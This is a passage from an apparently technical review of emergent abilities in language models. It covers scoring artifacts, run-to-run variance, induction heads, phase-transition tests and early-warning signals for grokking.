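| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. If a model has a 0.70 probability of getting each part right, it gets the whole answer right 0.08% of the time, so it will usually score exactly zero on a test with 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether measurement could explain sudden gains in GPT-3 models doing addition and multiplication. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also created jumps deliberately by requiring image classifiers to get several images in a row right. Accuracy on single images rose with network size, but under the stricter score the networks seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

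The image experiments show convincingly that a score can produce a jump. The GPT-3 results are weaker evidence, because the family had only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two scores, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled in BIG-Bench. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores.

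They reply to the point about classification that multiple choice also has a threshold. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 45% to 55% on every question, its accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. In a real test, however, questions differ in difficulty and should cross the threshold at different model sizes, which would make the total score rise gradually. This explanation therefore works only if many questions cross at about the same size.

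Mixing easy and hard questions can produce a jump in another way. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that, as models grow, performance on hard questions falls and then rises, while performance on easy ones rises, falls and rises again. Overall performance stays flat at first because the two trends cancel out, then surges once performance on easy questions starts improving again. Zhao therefore recommends separating questions by difficulty before claiming emergence, as well as varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

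### What a smoother score can and cannot show

A smoother score can reveal that a model was improving while its strict score stayed at zero, but this does not make the strict score wrong. A twenty-line program with one faulty line may not run, so someone who needs working programs gains very little when accuracy per line rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and a great deal when it rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, and do not claim that real jumps are impossible.

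Strict scoring can also greatly delay a visible gain. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates that, if the error per part shrinks as scale^(−α), requiring all k parts of an answer to be right multiplies the scale needed by about k^(1/α). Suppose α is 1/2 and the pass mark is a 90% chance of getting the whole question right. A 20-part question then requires an error of 0.53% per part, compared with 10% for a one-part question, and so needs about 360 times the scale.

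Averaging scores over the parts of an answer can also hide a real jump. If a model already gets 19 of 20 parts right and suddenly learns the last one, its average rises only from 95% to 100%, although it has gone from never giving a fully correct answer to always giving one.

A smooth score may also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. The Brier score sums the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others averages 1.02. If it learns only to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, but it still can't answer the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, and part of the smooth improvement they found could reflect less overconfidence in wrong answers.

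### Jumps that survive a continuous score

*Finite Certificates* also proves that a continuous score cannot turn a gradual change into a discontinuous one. A jump that persists under such a score is therefore better evidence of a change in the model.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

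Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the turning point it was no better than 0.75, the score from giving every option the same probability.

This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every flat stretch. But performance climbed gradually afterwards, so the remaining effect is a turning point rather than a jump. Results from the three model sizes also fell on roughly the same curve, whereas a phase transition that sharpens with model size should have made the larger models turn more abruptly. This is only a hint that the turn is a crossover, because Du and colleagues didn't measure how wide it was.

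*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small models that had to recall number sequences. The larger ones acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes acquired it at about the same loss. Loss is still an awkward control parameter, because it results from training and experimenters cannot set it directly. Its value also depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to other model families.

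A model may also be too shallow for a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve below a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The problem shows that small models can lack an ability for reasons other than scoring. But because layers come in whole numbers, some step is unavoidable, and it does not require collective behaviour. A minimum depth would explain a jump in large language models only if the task needed more layers than the smaller models had.

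*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure that stays close to exact match. Unlike an average, this score doesn't hide one hard part of an answer. Small networks trained on addition with different seeds fell into two groups under both exact match and the worst-token score.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a 2025 study of 12 abilities, treats some emergent abilities as phase transitions. It describes each with an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a threshold and a sharpness. The S-shape held up in 47 of 48 comparisons. Curves from different architectures also coincided once their axes were rescaled, which is called a curve collapse, with 94% of the variance explained.

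Schaeffer and colleagues' formula shows why neither result is enough. Suppose the loss per token falls with the number of weights N as (N/c)^(−a), where c and a are constants. The chance of getting all L tokens right is then

accuracy = exp(−L · (N/c)^(−a)) = exp(−(N/N_L)^(−a)), with N_L = c · L^(1/a)

The formula contains no phase transition, but it gives an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale of model size. Dividing N by N_L also makes the curves for all answer lengths collapse exactly onto one curve.

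A collapse is even weaker evidence if the threshold and sharpness come from the same curves it compares. Almost any set of S-curves will line up if each is shifted to its own midpoint and stretched to its own steepness. The study's abstract does not state whether the collapse used independent data. Lubana and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their square-root rescaling in advance, so their curves could have failed to line up.

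The study went beyond curve fitting. Its S-curves predicted data outside the fit four times as accurately as power laws did, but a power law is a weak comparison when a score can't exceed 100%, and the formula above would be a stronger one. The study also links the threshold to the complexity of the data (R² = 0.89) and the sharpness to the dynamics of training (R² = 0.76). These links would be informative if the researchers measured complexity separately from the thresholds. But the study connects its curves to mean-field theory, percolation and barrier crossing, which don't all involve a barrier, so the fit does not favour any of them.

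A more basic limitation of performance curves over model size is that they vary only size, whereas finite-size scaling also needs a separate control parameter. Researchers could vary the amount of training data at each of several model sizes and check whether performance rises over a narrower range of data in larger models.

### Other signs of a transition

Hong and Hong used several measures on their small Shakespeare model instead of fitting one curve, but they did not attempt a data collapse and left finite-size scaling to future work. Their main order parameter is the dispersion, the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window divided by the mean. It equals 1 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. During training, the dispersion of correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while that of incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong treat this swap as a sign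 of reorganisation.

A rising share of correct words automatically produces the swap in dispersion between correct and incorrect words. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion of correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while that of incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The dispersion therefore adds little independent evidence that the network reorganised.

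Hong and Hong also suggest that the network crossed a barrier, because the variety of incorrect words peaked around step 250 and then collapsed. A simpler explanation is that longer strings allow more kinds of mistake. There are 26 one-letter strings, 676 two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter strings, so a network that starts writing longer strings will produce many new errors until it learns which strings are words.

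*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims a transition in how strongly different abilities depend on one another, but not in the loss or in any single ability. In the Pythia family, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the loss followed a single power law almost perfectly. Even if the claimed transition is real, it cannot explain why one ability appears suddenly. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the language of phase transitions to describe a 45% drop in the dimension of a model's internal activity during legal reasoning. It compares only two sizes, 8 and 70 billion weights, and states that its data cannot distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth change.

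Compression allows a more controlled experiment than most comparisons of language models, because a researcher can store one trained model's weights with fewer and fewer digits while changing nothing else. The level of compression is then a clear control parameter. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), performance can collapse beyond a certain level of compression, and larger models can be compressed further before this happens. It is still unclear whether the collapse also becomes sharper in larger models.

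### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), although at least two of the ten people who tried each game could complete it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in September. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

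The scoring makes this rise look steeper. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, and a run stops when the model has taken about five times as many actions as a person. If successive models needed eight, four, two and one times as many actions as a person, they would score 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%, although each needed half as many actions as the one before. Later levels also count for more. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, with four times as many actions as a person, would score 0.4%.

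The gain is still large without squaring the ratio. If a model were equally efficient on every level, a score of 0.5% would become 7%, and a score of 79% would become 89%.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, can also produce a jump. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one. In one game, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers, with no change to its weights, but in another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation's March scores used no harness, whereas the standard harness lets a model carry notes forward, so the March and September figures may not be fully comparable.

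The models differ in many ways that their developers have not disclosed, possibly including size, training data, training methods and tools that run behind the interface. Release dates put the models in order, but a date is not a control parameter, because nobody can vary it while holding everything else fixed. The scores therefore show a fast gain, but not which change produced it or whether performance would have risen smoothly if someone had made that change in small steps.

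Training on similar puzzles is one possible cause. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 used the test's colour codes in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention them. Specialised systems can also score highly. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that runs offline. The competition used a different private set of games, but the result suggests that systems can pass 70% in more than one way.

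A developer could investigate the cause by training copies of one model on such games for different amounts of time, then testing them all with the same harness and counting both completed levels and actions. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the rise is steeper in larger models.

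## Why do some training runs gain an ability when others do not?

Most curves in the debate over emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. Training is partly random, so any point may come from a lucky or unlucky run. Chance matters a great deal for some abilities, because nearly every run either clearly acquires the ability or clearly does not, and a larger model or more data only makes acquiring it more likely.

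A gain can therefore be unpredictable in any single run and rare overall, but still occur at a reproducible rate. If one run in ten succeeds, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. But a researcher who trains 200 networks will get about 20 successes, usually between 12 and 28.

### Two clusters in long addition

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues measured such rates in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they had the networks write each answer backwards and gave them hints about which digits belonged together. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in their random seeds. In one series they varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in six-layer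 networks, and in the other they varied the number of layers from 1 to 12 with eight heads per layer.

At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. The clusters remained under the worst-token score described earlier, so strict marking did not create them. Under that score, they were clearest at sizes where successes and failures were more balanced.

As the networks grew, the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 5%:

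| Model size | Runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 43% |
| 4 | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 90% | 64.5% |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

Between the third and fourth sizes, the most common score jumps by 85 points, although the success rate rises by only 10. A researcher who trained one network at each size would have a 40% chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size determined by luck, and a 59% chance of seeing the curve fall at least once. A curve that rises, falls and rises again therefore suggests that the runs at each size form two clusters.

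Zhao and colleagues also drew curves that each used the same seed at every network size. Some curves jumped suddenly and others were nearly straight. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, and a search through hundreds of curves will find almost any shape, so this variation is not very striking.

For a second task, counting from one number to another, the researchers trained networks with 250 seeds at each size. As the networks became wider, average accuracy on long sequences first fell and then rose. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. Anyone who saw only the average might have concluded that wider networks counted less well.

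### A minimum size

In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, without the low cluster first spreading upwards and then splitting. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for learning the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single failed run at some size is poor evidence that networks of that size cannot learn the task.

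It is harder to judge how abrupt this threshold is, because layers and heads come in whole numbers. Even with 200 failures out of 200, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so a few smaller networks might succeed if someone trained thousands of them.

### Restarting a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used partial restarts. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. Then they trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

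When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most restarts scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models did not give their answers in the required format. At 10%, the restarts formed two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all 80 restarts scored around 25% or better. Most of the gain therefore came from following the format, although some restarts also recovered part of the original model's knowledge.

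The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001. By contrast, the loss on the training data had one smooth peak across 80 seeds. The clusters therefore do not simply separate generally good runs from generally bad ones.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned the format consistently at 10%, and its runs had mixed results only at lower percentages. This fits the idea that larger models are more likely to learn the format, but the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two, so size may not fully explain the difference.

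All 80 restarts inherited the same lower layers, so they were not full training runs and may have been more alike than independent models would be. Replacing the top layers also damaged a working model, and recovering from that damage may depend on chance in ways that ordinary training does not. The experiment shows that restarts can split into clusters, but not how often a language model trained from scratch would fail.

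### Two rules for forming a question

In a third experiment, both clusters corresponded to a rule that fitted the training examples. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The example questions fitted both a rule that moves the main verb and a rule that moves the first suitable verb. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first turns into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

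On sentences like this, a network that has learned the first rule scores 100% and one that has learned the second scores 0%. With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, their scores formed a single cluster around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

The researchers also varied how much of the training text had a structure that favours the first rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. A gradually changing success rate can explain many sudden jumps, but here the success rate itself seems to have changed steeply.

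### Fifty full training runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides independent full training runs for smaller language models. It adds nine new seeds to the original run at each of five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs per size. Average test scores varied little between seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

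Individual answers varied much more than the averages. Agreement between two runs was about halfway between chance and perfect. On questions with four options, this means two runs gave the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A stable average can therefore hide many differences between runs' abilities. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions became more alike again across runs late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did.

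### Induction heads

One sudden gain happens in nearly every run. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text and the text now reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. The first head copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
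2. The second head, the induction head, searches for a position that carries the current token, "Mrs". It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability of that word.

The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also cause errors, as in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where models with induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because they predicted "Mrs Dursley" instead.

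In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, a difference that rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. This means the models went from typically giving the correct 500th token less than 1.2 times the probability of the correct 50th token to giving it about 1.5 times that probability.

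One-layer models had neither induction heads nor this gain. Changing the architecture so that a single layer could combine information from neighbouring tokens gave one-layer models the ability and made deeper models gain it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from earlier text. This is strong causal evidence for small models, but for large ones the evidence is mostly that induction heads and the ability appeared at about the same time, seen in as few as 15 snapshots of training.

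The timing of this gain depends little on luck. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads appear is approximately proportional to

1/(B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts per step and C is their length in tokens. Doubling the length cuts the number of steps by about 35%, and doubling the number of texts cuts it by about 23%. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave closely matching times.

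Aoyama and colleagues also varied how often pairs of tokens recurred in the training text, and found a boundary between mixtures that produced induction heads and those that did not. They trained only one network on each of the 60 mixtures, so we can't tell from this experiment whether runs near the boundary split into two clusters, as the Qwen restarts did.

### Rarer abilities in the same models

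Baherwani and colleagues tested the ten runs of each Pythia size on several tasks of varying difficulty. They gave a model one prompt and counted the ability as present if, at the end of training, the model's most likely next token was correct. In a copying task, the prompt was a string followed by the same string without its last token. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but some smaller models never learned to copy the string. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

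The odds were different for other abilities. Even small models soon learned to complete a word they had already seen in the prompt, which agrees with the results on induction heads. Working out which of two people received something was much harder, and most runs still failed at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights).

A run that fails to gain an ability may only have needed more time. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of acquiring the ability in each 1,000 steps. By step 143,000, where Pythia's training ends, 51% of runs will have it. If a larger model has a 1% chance, 76% of its runs will. The success rate then depends partly on when training stops, and it rises smoothly with model size even though each run that gains the ability does so abruptly.

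Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to gain an ability because they have more attention heads, each of which may learn a useful pattern. If each head independently had a 5% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 34% of the time in a model with 8 heads and 96% of the time in a model with 64. In their experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads improved learning. But heads are not fully independent, since several often have to learn complementary patterns, and the earlier experiments on parity were evidence against a purely random search.

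### Copying attention into an earlier checkpoint

Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed low and then jumped from one saved checkpoint to the next, usually 1,000 steps later. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a change in attention caused the jump:

1. Run the later checkpoint, which has the ability, on the prompt and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace one head's attention pattern with the later one. Leave all its weights as they are.
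3. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

The last step recovered most of the gain. Replacing more heads raised the probability further, so the ability did not depend on any single head. In the copying task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy.

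This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, because the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right attention pattern into the right answer but did not yet produce that pattern. However, the test is somewhat generous, since a pattern that points to the token to be copied reveals much of the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure the recovery. Across different copying prompts in the largest model, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so the model reused some heads but far from all of them.

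The experiment compares two moments in one run, so it does not explain why another run never learned the attention pattern. Copying attention patterns from a successful run into a failed one would not work directly, because attention heads in the same position can have different roles in the two runs. Researchers could instead push the failed model's attention towards the relevant tokens. If the model then solved the task, attention to those tokens would be the missing part there too.

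Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights. There is little evidence from larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reports three further training runs, identical except for their random seeds, of a model with 35 billion weights. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. One low score in three runs is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

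### Are two clusters a sign of a first-order transition?

Two clusters of runs resemble two coexisting phases, and the control parameter changes how likely a run is to end up in each. The networks that learned to form questions are the closest match, because each cluster follows a different rule. Lavie and colleagues' calculation also predicts a first-order jump for the part of an induction head that copies the previous token.

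But clusters can form without a barrier or competing states. The three-layer linear network described earlier takes about 99 units of time to learn a feature if its weights start at 0.01, and the rise takes only about 2 units. If the starting weights vary evenly between 0.008 and 0.012 and every run stops at 99 units, about half the runs will have learned the feature and half will not, with only one in twenty caught in the middle of the rise. With another 30 units of training, the remaining runs would learn it too. A cluster of failures that persists through much longer training is therefore better evidence of a metastable state than clusters seen at a single stopping time.

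Another test is to compare systems of different sizes, but the sizes may need to span a very wide range. Grassberger, Christensen and colleagues (2011), in *Explosive Percolation is Continuous, but with Unusual Finite Size Behavior*, simulated variants of the random graph in which a rule for choosing between possible links delays the growth of large clusters. The distribution of the largest cluster's size had two peaks, and values between them became rarer as the graph grew, a pattern many physicists had taken as proof of a first-order transition. But the peaks also moved slowly together, so the transition was continuous. In one variant, the fitted exponent implies that the upper peak falls by only about a quarter as the graph grows from a thousand nodes to 67 million.

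Grassberger and colleagues attribute the two peaks to graphs that acquire a giant component suddenly but at slightly different thresholds. Training runs that gain an ability suddenly but at different times would produce similar peaks. To establish a first-order transition, researchers would therefore have to show that the gap between the clusters empties and that the clusters stay apart as the system grows.

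The physicists Jooyoung Lee and John Kosterlitz developed a related test, which estimates the height of the barrier from the histogram of results. If both peaks are equally high, the barrier is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their height to the height of the gap. With 60 runs at each peak and 6 in the gap, for example, the barrier would be 2.3. The barrier grows with system size at a first-order transition and stays constant at a continuous one. *Phase transitions in a lattice population model* adapts the test to a system that is out of equilibrium, as a network in training usually is. With 200 seeds, however, a barrier much above 4 is hard to measure, because the gap would contain only about one run.

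None of the seed experiments on language models made this comparison. The addition experiment varied only network size. The Qwen experiment has a separate control parameter, the percentage of MMLU questions, but it used only two model sizes, and they received different amounts of training. Repeating it with several sizes, all given the same amount of training, would allow a finite-size test.

Researchers can search for barriers more directly when runs share most of their starting weights. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on shared words, and others paid more attention to sentence structure. Juneja and colleagues averaged the weights of two copies in different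 proportions to trace a straight line between them. The loss rose along the line between copies with different strategies, but hardly at all between copies with the same strategy. In a similar task, copies well inside one cluster settled more firmly there as training continued.

This is the best evidence here that clusters can correspond to separate loss valleys. But higher loss along the straight line between two networks does not rule out a curved path that avoids it, and Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work that found such paths, with almost constant loss, between trained networks. The same test would suit the Qwen restarts, which also began with mostly identical weights.

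No one has tested for hysteresis in these experiments, although Ersoy and Wiesner produced it in small linear networks by raising and lowering weight decay. With the Qwen restarts, researchers could take models that had learned the answer format at 20% MMLU questions and slowly lower the percentage to 5%, then take models that had failed at 5% and slowly raise it to 20%. If there are two metastable states, the first group should keep the format at percentages where the second has not yet learned it. Networks also forget slowly for ordinary reasons, so the difference would be evidence of hysteresis only if it persisted when researchers repeated the procedure with much longer training at each step.

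## Can a sudden gain be predicted?

When runs with identical settings gain an ability at different times, and some never gain it, predicting whether and when one run will gain it requires measuring something in that run. The competing explanations imply different measurements, so attempts at prediction also test the explanations.

Before a continuous transition, fluctuations should grow and the system should recover more slowly from small disturbances. If a plateau is a slow escape from a saddle point, some internal quantity should grow throughout the plateau, as it did in the parity experiments. A first-order transition may give little warning, although recovery in Landau's function does slow near the end of the metastable range. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a study of systems that train on their own output, therefore overstates the case when it says that first-order transitions show no critical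 slowing down.

Some abrupt gains may involve no transition. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes a model of learning in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. In one run, the loss drops abruptly around epoch 1,500 without the network passing through a bifurcation, so a warning method based on detecting bifurcations would miss the gain.

A useful alarm must also stay silent in runs without a sudden gain. Suppose one run in 20 gains an ability, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 45 will give a correct alarm and 95 a false one, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false.

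### Detecting a change afterwards

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for transitions without choosing an ability to watch. They compared the text a model produces before and after a candidate point. If an output has probability p before and q after, their main measure is

D = ½ · Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

where the sum runs over all outputs. D is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sides have no output in common. If a model answers "true" 20% of the time before and 80% after, and "false" otherwise, D is 0.36.

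With short prompts, D peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 in Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. Each peak came from a single unusual checkpoint, after which the model returned almost to its earlier behaviour. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side makes such false alarms less likely, but D then can't be calculated until more than 5,000 steps after the change.

D can also peak when no ability has changed. When the prompt was just a number, Pythia's output changed sharply between the prompts "2020" and "2021". Arnold and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's tokenizer, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 on as two.

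Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the complexity measure k from singular learning theory. They estimated it at each checkpoint by sampling nearby weight settings, and divided training into stages where the estimate levelled off. A language model with 3 million weights went through five stages. In the first four, it learned which tokens follow each other, then learned common phrases, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and then formed induction heads. They found no change in the network that corresponded to the fifth stage.

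Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries on a smoothed curve of the whole training run, so their method detects stages but does not predict them. Complexity fell while the previous-token heads were forming, which conflicts with most accounts of stagewise learning, in which a network grows more complex at each step. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed, which may be an early warning. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished network.

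### Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether a larger model would pass a test on which current models only guess. They used the fact that fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, makes an ability appear in weaker models. More examples make it appear in weaker models still. They described the scores by

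score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on general text, B is the score from guessing, A is a slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They measured how E shifts with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. They also left out the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method worked. It could predict gains that needed up to 4.3 times as much training compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

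This prediction was not a blind test, because Snell and colleagues chose tests that the larger models were already known to pass and compared different forms of the curve on those same tests. They included no test that the larger models kept failing, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They made one forecast without knowing the outcome, that LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed on a hard programming test at about 325 billion weights. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

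In that forecast, a difference of 0.15 in loss separated a model with 70 billion weights from one with 325 billion, so an error of 0.1 in loss at that scale would be nearly a threefold error in model size. The same error matters less for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.

The method probably works because small models have made progress that prompting does not reveal. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up a change inside the model. A forecast based on loss also cannot identify which of several similar runs will succeed. Baherwani and colleagues found that runs of the same size gained the same ability at random points in training.

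### Spectral entropy and grokking

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, proposed a warning sign for grokking. They measured how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over its 128 directions:

H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i / ln 128

Here p_i is the share of the variance in direction i. H is 1 if all directions have equal shares, and about 0.61 if 19 directions have equal shares and the rest have none.

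Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, with ten seeds. The entropy fell from about 0.78, and the networks generalised after 14,360 steps on average. They give 0.609 as the critical threshold, but this is the average entropy when the networks generalised. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks generalised before their entropy fell to the threshold.

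The reported lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule that raises an alarm when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. The rule gave advance warning in all ten runs, but only for the last 7% of the average wait.

The rule did less well when networks learned to combine permutations of five objects, giving advance warning in only five of ten. The entropy at generalisation was also higher on that task, at 0.655, so anyone using a threshold would need completed runs to set it. A network without attention had not generalised after 80,000 steps, even though its entropy fell to 0.15. The results for multiplication and subtraction add less support than they seem to, because the paper reports identical averages for both (21,560 steps and an entropy of 0.589), which would be unlikely in separate experiments.

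Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the remaining time:

steps left = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

This gives about 9,700 steps at H = 0.75 and 1,300 at H = 0.65, with a margin of roughly 6,000 steps either way. The paper's much smaller error of 3% to 4% is for a forecast made one step before generalisation. At that stage, a rule that always predicted generalisation at the next step would be even more accurate. The paper's advance warning of 12,370 steps is measured from the point when the forecast first comes within 20% of the right answer, and nobody can identify that point until the run is over.

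The formula outperformed six other predictors, including the weight norm, but the comparison did not include the number of steps already completed as a predictor. The time remaining before the gain shrinks as training goes on, so any quantity that declines steadily will predict it to some extent.

One experiment tested whether the fall in entropy causes generalisation by mixing 10% of another example's activity into each example during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). When the weight norm was also kept on its usual course, 28 of 30 networks generalised, about 8,300 steps late on average, and the statistical evidence for a delay was much stronger. The weight norm is therefore unlikely to explain the delay.

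It is less clear that entropy does. Mixing unrelated examples in this proportion reduces the variance in every direction by the same 18%, which leaves H unchanged. The mixing can therefore affect entropy only by changing how the network learns, and anything that slows learning could delay both the fall in entropy and the gain. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such side effects.

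### Alarms that come very early

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a warning signal designed on modular arithmetic on two new tasks. The method takes a training step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats this from the same starting weights in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the two final sets of weights. The more the slope of the loss varies from place to place, the further apart they can end. The warning triggers when this distance, scaled by the size of the steps, exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

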